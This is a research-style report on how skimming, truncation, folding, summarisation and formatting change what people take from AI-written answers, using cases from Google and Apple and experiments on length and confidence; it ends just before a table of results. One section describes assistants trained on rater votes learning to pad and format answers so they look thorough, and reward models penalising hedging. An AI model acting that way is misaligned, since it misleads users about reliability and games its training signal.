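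The correction texts told readers outright that a particular claim was a myth, while Ecker's burglary stories left readers to notice for themselves that the headline was misleading. This may explain the different results. The eighth sentence of the refund answer is closer to the burglary stories, since it states the exclusion without connecting it to the "yes" at the top. "The 14-day rule doesn't apply if your fare is non-flexible" would probably be harder to miss, but only for readers who got that far.

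### Readers who already have a view

A reader's own first guess can also affect what she takes from an answer. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking 2,683 people to rate the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag before each headline, another saw it alongside, and a third saw it immediately after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

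Tags shown after the headline worked best, reducing mistaken ratings a week later by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside it. Tags shown beforehand made no reliable difference to belief in false headlines, with mistakes rising by 6.6% in one experiment and falling by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues think the later tag works as feedback. A reader who has just judged a headline to be true learns she was wrong, and the surprise makes the correction easier to remember. If she already knows the headline is false, she may barely process it.

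This may be a good argument for making people guess before they see an AI answer when the aim is to learn something, but it is weaker for ordinary questions. The traveller needs to be right about her ticket today and doesn't much care whether she remembers the policy next month. Brashier and colleagues also point out that people who scroll mindlessly may form such weak first impressions that there is little for feedback to correct. This may often be true of skimmers.

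Forming a view first also makes people harder to persuade. In Wang's study, about half of all ratings didn't change when the AI summary appeared, and the summary had less influence on participants who had already read reviews. Whether that is good depends on whether the reviews or the summary are right.

### For and against answer-first

The main argument for putting the answer first is that many people will stop reading early whatever the writer does. Readers of long AI answers spend more of their time near the beginning, so fewer of them will see a conclusion in the last paragraph. Those who miss it may infer one from what they did read. If an answer begins with three reasons why a refund might be difficult, a skimmer may well decide that the answer is no. An early conclusion also helps skimmers judge whether the rest is worth reading, and people who read everything seem to lose little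 from having it first. Journalists have put the most important facts first for more than a century, because readers stop partway and editors cut from the bottom.

The argument against putting the answer first is that the conditions then come too late. Duggan and Payne's account of skimming holds that people leave a text when they stop getting much out of it. A confident "yes" gives the traveller what she came for, so the next sentence seems less worth reading. Putting the answer first may therefore make more people stop early, as well as suiting those who already do, although it would take an experiment to show this. The headline studies raise a smaller concern that people who keep reading may interpret the conditions to fit the opening answer instead of revising their first impression.

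These arguments conflict most when the true answer is "it depends", as it is for the refund. Suppose 100 travellers ask about their tickets, 60 with flexible fares and 40 with non-flexible ones. Half of each group stops after the first sentence, and everyone who reads to the end gets it right. If the answer opens with "Yes, within 14 days of purchase", 30 of the 50 who stop early are right and 20 are wrong.

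Suppose the answer instead starts with the conditions, opening with "Your confirmation email shows your fare type under the price", and ends with the conclusion. None of the 50 readers who stop early is misled, but none gets an answer either, including the 30 who could have had a simple "yes". This version could still be better if a mistaken "yes" costs someone the price of a ticket and a missing answer delays her by two minutes. It would be worse if people who find no answer assume they can get a refund.

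Both versions are worse than opening with "Yes if your fare is flexible, no if it isn't," which also puts the answer first and is only ten words long. A reader who stops there gets the right answer if she knows her fare type, and otherwise at least knows what to look up. The original opening failed because it gave the answer for one group of customers as if it applied to everybody. Opening with only "It depends" would be accurate, but it would help readers who stop early no more than the sentence about the confirmation email did.

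The wording of that first sentence could matter as well. "Yes, within 14 days of purchase, if your fare is flexible" includes the condition, but someone who reads only the "yes" will miss it. "Flexible fares are refundable within 14 days; non-flexible fares aren't" is safer because it has no "yes" to read on its own, though readers take slightly longer to get their answer.

This works because the refund depends mostly on one thing. If it also depended on who sold the ticket, whether the traveller had used a discount code and whether the train was cancelled, an opening sentence that covered everything would be unreadable. It would then make sense to lead with the conditions that change the answer for the most people or make a mistake most expensive. A chat assistant could instead ask the traveller what kind of ticket she has before answering. If it can see her booking, it can start with "No,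 your Saver ticket is non-flexible, so you can't get a refund."

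## What is lost when an answer is cut, folded or shortened

Even a writer who puts the crucial condition in the first sentence doesn't control how much of the answer readers see. The app or website that displays the answer may cut it, fold part of it away or replace it with a shorter version. Unlike someone who stops reading early, a reader shown only part of the answer may not know there is more to go back to.

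### Why a shorter version of a true text can be false

Some deletions are harmless. If it is true that the train is late and the café is shut, then it is also true that the train is late. Qualifications are different because they limit what a speaker has committed to. Without the qualification, what remains is a claim that the speaker never made. Five kinds are common:

| Qualification | True statement | After deletion |
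|---|---|---|
| Negation | The pool is not open on Mondays. | The pool is open on Mondays. |
| Condition | You can swim here if the green flag is up. | You can swim here. |
| Exception | Every train stops at Ely except the 17:40. | Every train stops at Ely. |
| Attribution | The landlord says the tenant broke the window. | The tenant broke the window. |
| Hedge | The bridge may close on Friday. | The bridge closes on Friday. |

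Deleting the negation reverses the statement. Deleting the exception also makes the statement false, but only about one train. The other three short versions could be true. The tenant may have broken the window, but the only evidence in the original was the landlord's claim, so readers of the short version will be surer than that claim justifies.

Whether a word is safe to delete depends on the rest of the sentence. "Anna bought a red car" implies that she bought a car, so software can safely delete "red". But deleting it from "Anna didn't buy a red car" leaves "Anna didn't buy a car", which is false if she bought a blue one. Linguists call negated contexts like this downward-entailing, meaning that a statement gets stronger there when its terms become more general. Software therefore can't avoid such errors just by protecting words like "not", "if" and "except", because an ordinary adjective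 can matter as much.

Whether a sentence is accurate can also depend on other sentences. In the refund answer, a separate sentence excludes non-flexible fares. Deleting it leaves the other nine sentences unchanged, but makes the opening "yes" wrong for some of the company's customers.

### Four ways to show less of a text

The crudest method is to cut the text at a fixed length. A limit of 50 words would end the refund answer at "The money goes", about 30 words before the exclusion. The cut doesn't depend on what the text means, so it may remove a vital sentence or a useless one. Readers can at least tell from the broken sentence that something is missing.

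Folding keeps the whole text on the page but hides part of it behind a button. In Growth Memo's study, most people pressed "Show more" but then didn't scroll very far. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Expandable Drop Downs* shows AI Overviews folded into several sections that open separately. The headings matter a lot in that format, because a traveller would be much more likely to open "Fares without refunds" than "Other details".

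Extraction takes a passage from a page and shows it alone. Google did this with featured snippets long before it had AI Overviews. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) describes them as information taken from web pages and highlighted at the top of the results, often in response to questions. An extract can repeat its source word for word and still mislead. Suppose the rail company's website has the heading "Flexible fares", and under it the line "You can claim a refund within 14 days." The line is true of flexible fares, but without the heading it wrongly implies that all fares are refundable.

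Re-summarising replaces the text with a shorter version, usually to fit a small display such as a phone's lock screen. A model might reduce the whole refund answer to "Ticket refundable within 14 days". This can lose the exclusion, just as a cut can, and it can also introduce mistakes because the model rewords the answer. The result reads as a complete statement, so it doesn't look as if anything is missing.

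The same information can go through several of these steps. For example, an AI Overview condenses several web pages, Google folds the overview, and someone sends a friend a screenshot of the visible part.

### A seizure list without its heading

In October 2021, a Twitter user posted a comparison between a Google featured snippet, shown for a search about what to do after a seizure, and the page it came from. The page, from the hospital system University of Utah Health, listed things not to do when someone is having a seizure: hold the person down, put anything in their mouth, attempt CPR during the seizure, or give them food or water before they are alert again. The words "do not" were in the heading above the list, and Google's snippet showed the list without the heading.

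Anyone who trusted the snippet would have taken these as things to do. Each item was a complete instruction, so the list looked like ordinary first-aid advice. People searching for help during an emergency are unlikely to open the page and compare. According to PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation*, the technology site The Verge confirmed the report at the time. When PhoneArena wrote about it about two months later, the same question no longer brought up the dangerous text.

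That dealt with one search, but the same thing could happen to any list whose only negation is in the heading. Here, one deletion reversed four instructions. A check for matching words would have passed the snippet because Google hadn't changed the list itself, though a check on meaning, like the one Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery later used for AI Overviews, would probably have caught the error.

This failure didn't require a language model to write anything, so models that make things up are not the only cause of such failures. People who write web pages can help prevent them by adding the word "Don't" to each item in a list of things to avoid. "Don't hold her down" and "Don't put anything in her mouth" keep their meaning wherever they appear.

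### Apple's summaries of news alerts

Apple's set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, reached the United Kingdom in December 2024 and included a feature that combined several notifications from the same app into one short summary. Within days, an iPhone displayed a summarised BBC News alert that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. Mangione, who was under arrest for the killing of the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself.

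A person who glanced at the alert would have concluded that the BBC had reported this. The summary's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, so nothing else in it gave the reader a reason for doubt.

The Mangione error must be more than a lost qualification, because deleting a "not" or an "if" from a report of his arrest wouldn't make him the person who was shot. Some of the feature's other mistakes are closer to lost qualifications. One summary of New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The police may never catch a person named in a warrant, so leaving out the warrant is a lot like leaving out "may". BBC News saw this alert only in a screenshot and couldn't verify it.

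Pixel Envy's blog post *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* gives another example. A summary mentioned a "vaccine lawyer" who was helping to pick health officials, but the story was about an anti-vaccine lawyer.

AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence summaries are still screwing up headlines* covers a sports alert from January 2025 announcing that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, when he had only played his semi-final. Littler did win the final the following night, so readers who trusted the alert were misinformed for about a day. But he could have lost, and the BBC's report gave no grounds for saying who would win.

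Apple at first declined to comment on the BBC's complaint. In January 2025 it promised an update to make clear when AI had written a summary, which critics thought inadequate. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that later that month Apple switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of iOS 18.3, and put the summaries for other apps in italics. AP noted that only a relatively small group of users and developers had the test version.

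Apple brought the news summaries back in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26. It told users that it had improved them and let people turn them on or off for each category of app, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). News summaries now appeared in italics, and 9to5Mac showed their new subtitle, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". People who turned them on also saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes this warning and treats it as a bad sign for a feature that depends on accuracy. The German technology site heise was also doubtful, and the headline of its report, *AI summaries reactivated*, mentioned "more strange news snippets".

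The italics and the subtitle restore one kind of qualification, attribution, by showing that Apple's software wrote the words and the BBC didn't. This protects the BBC's reputation more than it protects the reader. To learn that the lawyer is against vaccines, she still has to open the story, which the feature is meant to save her from doing. The red warning is more explicit, but it appeared on the settings screen, and someone who reads it once in July may not remember it when a false alert arrives in October.

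### Health warnings behind "Show more"

Google's AI Overviews on medical questions come with a general warning. The full version describes the overview as informational, advises people to consult a professional for a diagnosis or medical advice, and ends "AI responses may include mistakes." *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* (Gregory, February 2026) reported the Guardian's finding that people did not see this warning when they first got medical advice. To see it, they had to press "Show more" and go to the end of the expanded text, where it appeared in smaller, lighter type.

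A person who read only the visible part would see medical advice at the top of Google without this warning, and might well think it more reliable than it is. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Guardian that this was a particular risk for people who read quickly. Sonali Sharma, a researcher at Stanford, thought the overview's position made this worse, because an apparently complete answer at the top of the page reassures people and makes them less likely to press the button that leads to the warning. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the warning to come first, in the same size type as the rest.

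Google did not deny the Guardian's account of where the warning appeared. A spokesperson replied that overviews often mention seeking medical attention in the text itself, when appropriate.

This defence is stronger than it may seem, because the general warning hedges the whole answer without correcting any particular error, such as a wrong drug dose. Specific advice such as "See a doctor today if the pain spreads to your arm" would be much more useful to a patient, and it could be in the visible part. Hiding the general warning is therefore less serious than removing "do not" from a list of instructions. Whether people take any notice of such warnings when they see them is a separate question.

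But Google's reply holds only if overviews do contain specific advice of this kind, and the company gave no figures. The audit of baby-care and pregnancy questions found that most overviews lacked basic medical safeguards, so the general warning may have been the only one in those overviews.

A few weeks earlier, the Guardian had published examples of misleading health overviews. According to Search Engine Journal, Google told the newspaper that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that as far as it could tell the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. If the screenshots left out relevant advice, they misrepresented the full overviews. But they may still have shown what many people saw, since anyone who doesn't press "Show more" sees only part of the overview.

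Google also removed some overviews. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) names two of the searches, both for the normal range of liver tests. Such questions are hard to answer briefly because the normal range depends on the laboratory and the patient's age and sex. An answer that gives only a range leaves out the conditions under which it applies.

In August 2026, Google confirmed that it was now opening some overviews in full, without readers having to press "Show more" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button*, 2026). The company said it did this for topics where, according to its systems, a full overview was most useful, and that people found Search more helpful as a result. If a reader has already started to scroll, the overview stays folded so that they don't lose their place.

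Kerns (2026) reports in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that every definition search he tried on a desktop computer gave him a fully open overview, while the same searches on a phone still gave him a folded one. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* that by November Google was opening overviews for all definition searches.

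None of these announcements dealt with medical warnings. If Google opened its health overviews in the same way, readers would no longer need to press a button to reach the warning, but if the warning stayed at the bottom, they would still have to get through the whole answer first.

Opening an overview can also hide information, because it pushes the other results down the page. Kerns found that the overview often filled his entire browser window, so he had to scroll to see any links. Allawati's experiment showed that people look much less at anything they have to scroll to, so they may overlook a result whose title or extract contains the missing exception. Whether this is worse for the reader than folding, which hides the end of the overview, probably depends on whether the model put the exception in the overview at all.

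Google can also omit the label that identifies an answer as AI-generated. In *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, Schwartz found in October 2026 that some overviews on desktop computers had no "AI Overview" label, while the phone versions still did (Schwartz, 2026). Without the label, a reader may not realise that a model wrote the answer, a loss of attribution much like the one Apple had to repair.

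### Experiments on longer and shorter extracts

The three cases show that a display can turn good information into bad, but not how often this happens or how many people believe the result. To find out, researchers would need to give people the same answer in full and in shortened form, then test what they believe. Experiments on the length of search extracts come fairly close, but most predate AI summaries and measured something else.

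*Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a review of research on search, describes a 2007 eye-tracking experiment in which Edward Cutrell and Zhiwei Guan showed people search results with extracts of one line, two or three lines, or six or seven lines. Longer extracts helped people looking for a piece of information but hindered people trying to find a particular website. Cutrell and Guan thought the extra text hindered the second group by drawing attention away from the web address. A later experiment by Kaisser and colleagues found that the length people preferred also depended on the kind of search.

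In 2017, David Maxwell and colleagues showed 53 participants search results with either titles alone or titles with one, two or four fragments of text from the page. People preferred the longer versions and thought them more informative. But they were no better at picking out the relevant documents, because the extra text made them more likely to click on both relevant and irrelevant results. *Abstractive Snippet Generation* (2020) draws the same conclusion from this line of research, and cites work on phones which concluded that two or three sentences are ideal.

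These experiments don't show that shortening is harmless. In all of them, the extract was meant to help people choose a page, so a bad one made them waste a click or miss a document. When people take the extract as the answer, a bad one can leave them with a false belief. Two or three sentences may be an excellent length for deciding whether to open the rail company's page, but someone who reads only the first three sentences of the refund answer won't learn about non-flexible fares.

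Research on featured snippets is closer to the problem, since people use them as answers, but much of it examines the text without testing what readers believe. Nguyen (2021), for example, compared the drug information in Google's snippets with official American medication guides for ten drugs. Nguyen assessed completeness as well as accuracy, so the study is better at detecting omissions than an audit that checks only the claims on the screen. *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid* applied a similar method to emergencies, including seizures, in the winter of 2022–23, using Red Cross guidelines as the standard.

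*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) cites earlier work in which people were less likely to answer a question correctly when the search results favoured wrong information, and more likely when they favoured correct information. A snippet that has lost its "not" is wrong information, so it would probably do some harm. It is hard to say how much, because that work concerned the balance of the results as a whole and not a single shortened passage.

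A more recent experiment, *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), included search pages with an AI overview and others with a copilot, an AI assistant meant to support the searcher's own judgement. Only about two-thirds of the participants viewed any search results. Those who did answered correctly in 62% of cases, compared with 40% for those who didn't.

The 22-point gap is large, but viewing results may not have caused it. Participants chose whether to look, and people who look may also be more careful in other ways. The 40% is also odd, because guessing between yes and no would get about half the answers right. Either something drew participants towards wrong answers, or they had another option, such as saying they were unsure.

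Many participants in the experiment hadn't clicked on any result, which suggested that the extracts alone might have given them an answer. The researchers therefore had a language model sort the extracts into those that supported only "yes", only "no", both or neither. The same simple method could show whether a text supports different answers after a display shortens it. For example, the full refund answer supports both "yes" and "no", depending on the fare, but supports only "yes" when cut to 50 words.

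An experiment on cutting would also have to separate the effect of a shorter text from the effect of a missing qualification. If people do worse with the first 50 words of the refund answer than with all 110, the reason may be the missing exclusion or just having less information. A third group could get 50 words that include the exclusion but leave out the booking reference and the payment card. If those travellers judged their own tickets as accurately as the people who saw the full answer, the choice of which sentences to keep would matter much more than the answer's length.

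## Bullets, bold type and length

Layout can affect what a skimmer learns from an answer, even when the app shows every word, because it influences which words she reads. A model can present the same facts as one paragraph, a list under headings, or several paragraphs with key phrases in bold.

### What formatting could do to a skimmer

Bullets give every point its own line. Skimmers pay more attention to the beginnings of paragraphs, and they may treat the start of each bullet the same way. If the eighth bullet of the refund answer started with "Non-flexible fares", a traveller skimming the list might well notice it.

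The danger is that writers usually shorten sentences when they turn them into bullets, and often drop the words that connect one point to another. Suppose the rail company's rule is "You can get a refund if your fare is flexible, but if you have a paper ticket, you must post it back first." As bullets, this might become:

- Refunds available
- Flexible fares
- Paper tickets: post back first

When a bullet drops the "if" from a refund rule, a reader can't tell whether a flexible fare is required for a refund or is just one of several fares that qualify. A bullet can still include the condition, as in "Refunds for flexible fares only", which fits on one line.

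Bold type draws skimming readers to a few words. If a model put "14 days" and "five working days" in bold, the traveller would probably remember the deadlines and miss the exclusion. Putting "does not cover non-flexible fares" in bold might help her as much as moving that sentence nearer the top.

Headings help readers find the part they need and skip the rest, but only if they know which part applies to them. A traveller who doesn't realise that her Saver ticket is non-flexible has no reason to stop at a heading about non-flexible fares.

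A reader can see how long an answer is without reading it. If she takes length as a sign of thoroughness, she may trust the answer more because of paragraphs she skipped.

Much of this is guesswork, because no one seems to have published an experiment comparing what people believe about a question after reading the same AI answer in bullets or in prose. Researchers have tested other changes of form, and some helped readers.

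### Fading the less important words

*An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024) describes GP-TSM (grammar-preserving text saliency modulation), a tool that shows the less important parts of a paragraph in lighter grey. The tool prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to delete words that add little to the meaning while keeping the paragraph readable, then repeats this on the shortened version until GPT-4 deletes nothing more. Words deleted in the first round appear faintest, and words that are never deleted stay black.

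A skimmer can therefore read only the black words and still get complete sentences. Even the faintest words are legible, so she can go back to them if the software has faded something that matters to her. Gu and colleagues chose to fade words rather than use bold because bold type draws the eye, and they wanted to suggest what readers could skip.

Eighteen people tested GP-TSM on passages of about 450 words from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. They worked as fast as they could and answered four questions on each passage. They scored higher with GP-TSM than with plain text and finished in about eight minutes on average, roughly a minute faster.

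Participants also tried a version that faded a similar share of the words but chose them by how common they were, and they scored lower with it than with plain text. "Not", "if" and "only" are very common, so a rule like this is likely to fade the words that qualifications depend on. Gu and colleagues didn't test whether that explains the lower scores. The text may also have been hard to read because the dark words didn't form sentences.

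*Why Do Skimmers Perform Better with Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM)?* (2024) used eye tracking and found that the shading changed where students looked. With GP-TSM, 24 students skipped 25% of the darkest words and 44% of the faintest. When the same passages appeared in plain black text, students skipped those two groups of words at almost equal rates, 30% and 28%.

But readers still tended to look at words the tool had faded, such as "however" and "therefore", and at the beginnings and ends of paragraphs. They seem to want the connecting words that bullets often leave out.

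The students found reading with GP-TSM less demanding, but it didn't clearly improve their understanding. On average, they answered 0.71 of two questions correctly, compared with 0.62 for plain text, and the difference was not significant. The evidence that shading helps comprehension therefore comes mainly from Gu's small experiments, while the evidence that it directs attention is stronger.

Directing attention helps only if the software emphasises the right words. GPT-4 might fade the exclusion in the refund answer as a minor detail, which would make the traveller more likely to skip it. That would still be better than hiding it behind a button, because she could see that the text was there. Bold type in a chat answer probably directs attention too, but neither paper tested it.

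### Formats that feel clearer

A format can be much more pleasant to read without making people much better informed. Méndez and Such (2026), in *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*, gave each of 454 UK adults either OpenAI's or TikTok's privacy policy in one of five formats. Participants marked eight statements about the policy as true or false. In the table below, the "scrolling story" showed animated explanations beside the full text as people scrolled, and the "label" was a grid modelled on food nutrition labels.

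| Format | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Label | 78.1% |
| Label with a link to the full text | 75.6% |
| Scrolling story | 75.5% |
| Ordinary text | 73.6% |
| Interactive chart | 72.7% |

The best and worst formats were only about five percentage points apart, on a test where guessing would score 50%. Méndez and Such compared every format with the scrolling story, and only the label on its own did reliably better. Ordinary text scored slightly above the scrolling story in one part of their analysis and slightly below it in another, so it is less clear how those two compare.

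Format affected how people felt about reading much more than how well they understood the text. On five-point scales, readers rated the scrolling story half a point clearer than ordinary text and about 0.6 points less demanding. A developer who asked users only which format was clearest could easily overestimate how much a new layout had helped them understand.

The experiment may underestimate how much format affects skimmers. Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds with the policy and were instructed to consult it while answering, so they needed to find facts rather than remember them after a quick look. Méndez and Such also removed 143 people who had failed attention checks or seemed to be answering at random, and some of them had probably skimmed.

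*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reports a similar result for AI-written text. Eighteen graduate students looked at the reasoning of several AI models as a debate transcript, as 12 separate attempts with a vote count, or as a diagram. Comprehension was 79% to 82% in all three formats, but the diagram took noticeably less effort than the separate attempts.

The speed at which text appears can change what people think of it. Many chat apps display an answer gradually, as the model generates it. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine using an AI writing tool and showed them passages that appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute. Some passages appeared backwards or in random order. The researchers assigned passages to speeds at random, so differences in the writing shouldn't explain the results.

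People rated the quality of the writing highest when it appeared at 600 words a minute. Zhou and colleagues had predicted no effect on quality, and they found a small one, with the way the text appeared accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings. One participant wrote that slow text gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which made the response seem more accurate. But the passages were fiction and writing for a tourist agency, and the researchers didn't test comprehension, so it isn't clear whether speed would change what readers believe about something like a refund.

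### Long explanations and misplaced confidence

There is more direct evidence on length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Mark Steyvers and his colleagues tested 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with an AI model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, while others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Newer models have superseded all three.

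The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, which participants never saw. They checked how well the model's confidence and the participants' confidence matched the truth.

One measure was calibration error. If people are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of will be right. To calculate the error, the researchers grouped answers by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. For example, suppose people are 90% sure of 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and 50% sure of another 100, of which 50 are right. The differences are 30 points and zero, so the calibration error is 15 points, or 0.15. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's.

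The other measure was discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's score and the readers'.

These were the results when people saw the models' ordinary explanations:

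| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Readers were mostly too confident in the answers to the multiple-choice questions. The calibration gap for GPT-4o was small partly because the model was also badly calibrated, though it was underconfident. People who read its answers were no better than other readers at telling right answers from wrong ones.

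A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. Some participants' questions came with only a nine-word statement, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with only the statement, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But their discrimination score, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement. Both scores are close to chance, and the data slightly favour no real difference between them.

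A longer explanation also gives more reasons, so this was not a pure test of length. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people processed the explanations superficially and used length as a cue, but some may have read the reasons carefully and found them convincing. Most lacked the knowledge to check them. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the AI was right in 39% of those cases. A skimmer who knows the subject may be in a similar position, because she can't check reasons she hasn't read.

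The size of the gaps probably depends on the model. The researchers deliberately chose many questions that were hard for the models, so only 50% to 63% of the answers in the question sets were right. Current models would get more of them right, so the same level of trust would be less misplaced. The effect of length is more likely to have lasted, because it comes from how people judge explanations, but an experiment with today's longer answers could show otherwise.

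People judged more accurately whether the answers were correct when the wording matched the model's own confidence, for example when an explanation began "I am not sure" and the model had assigned its answer a low probability. Discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and calibration error fell for all three models. The researchers estimated this by selecting the responses in which wording and confidence happened to match, not by testing new participants. The matched wording didn't make people's own answers more accurate, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

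### Why assistants write long, formatted answers

Assistants use bullets so often partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters slightly prefer bullets, the assistant may learn to use them everywhere, because adding bullets is easier than improving the content.

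*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined almost 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160, and winners more often contained lists and bold type. Longer answers may have won because they were more useful, so these votes don't prove that people like length for its own sake.

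The researchers therefore gave AI judges pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature. GPT-4 Turbo, which developers often used in place of human raters, favoured the version with bold type in about 90% of pairs and the version with a list in about 76%. Adding examples that favoured lists raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, even though they made up only 0.7% of its training data.

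LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organisation behind Chatbot Arena adjusted its rankings for length, headings, bold type and lists. Length had the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. Headings and bold type had even smaller effects. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that formatted answers had done well largely because they were longer. With the full adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth.

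A year later, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar preference among users of the company's own chat app. Answers 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 English words) longer than the competing answer won 67% of comparisons, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers with more formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but like LMSYS it warns that such patterns could have other causes.

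These votes don't show that people read the long answers. A user can vote for an answer with an extra 1,500 words after reading only the first 100, and even annotators often decide before they finish reading. An assistant trained on such votes may learn to write answers that look thorough to people who skim them.

People don't always choose the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test set of Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter answer to one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Some newer reward models are even biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, with correct answers that averaged either 171 or 477 words. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this preference,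 penalised length so much that they could prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one.

All five reward models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. An assistant trained with such a reward model could learn to leave out statements of uncertainty, and readers would then not see them however the answer was formatted.

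Formatting can still distort the tests that developers use to compare reward models. *UNMASK* (2026) searched one of these tests, RewardBench2, for superficial features that predict which answer counts as better. In the factual accuracy section, headings were one such feature, so a reward model could get some comparisons right without checking any facts.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Neither happened when they trained it without the penalty. Larger models may behave differently. If they don't, skimmers would get answers short enough to read in full, but with more mistakes and less warning of them.

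Developers can also tell a model how to format its answers. In instructions published in 2025, Anthropic told its Claude 4 models to write explanations in prose, without bullets or much bold type, unless the user asked for a list. Prose makes it easier to keep a condition attached to the statement it limits, but it can also leave that condition in the middle of a paragraph, where a skimmer may not look.

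## Caveats, warnings, explanations and citations

Developers can also help readers decide how far to trust an answer by highlighting doubtful words or by adding a disclaimer, a hedge like "I'm not sure", an explanation or a link to a source. These additions can only affect readers who notice them, and many skimmers won't.

A reader who notices a warning may be less willing to rely on the answer, which helps her only if the answer is wrong. A warning that makes people reject right and wrong answers equally often has only lowered their trust. A good warning leads people to follow fewer wrong answers while still following the right ones.

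Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and puts "AI can make mistakes" under every one. Seeing the warning doesn't help a reader judge a particular answer, which still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the warning instead appears under only 17 answers, 8 of them wrong and 9 right, an answer with the warning has a 47% chance of being wrong, compared with about 2% for an answer without it. A warning under every answer can still remind people to check, but that is useful only if they are able and willing to do so.

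### A disclaimer, highlighting and a missing answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three additions to AI advice in an experiment with 400 people in the United States. Each person tried two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was bad, and paid small bonuses for correct answers.

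One group saw the advice as the model wrote it. Another saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information and saying that the assistant might not know enough about their situation. A third group saw words highlighted in pink if the model had given them a probability below about 61%, and in red if it was below about 37%. The last group got reasoning that pointed to an answer but had to work out the answer themselves.

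Asking each question before and after the AI gives advice shows what the advice changed. If someone chooses option A alone and again after the AI recommends A, we can't tell whether they relied on the AI. The researchers therefore counted only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, about 87% of the LSAT cases. Over-reliance was the share of bad advice people followed, and under-reliance was the share of good advice they ignored. The researchers also divided the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often.

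These were the results for the LSAT questions:

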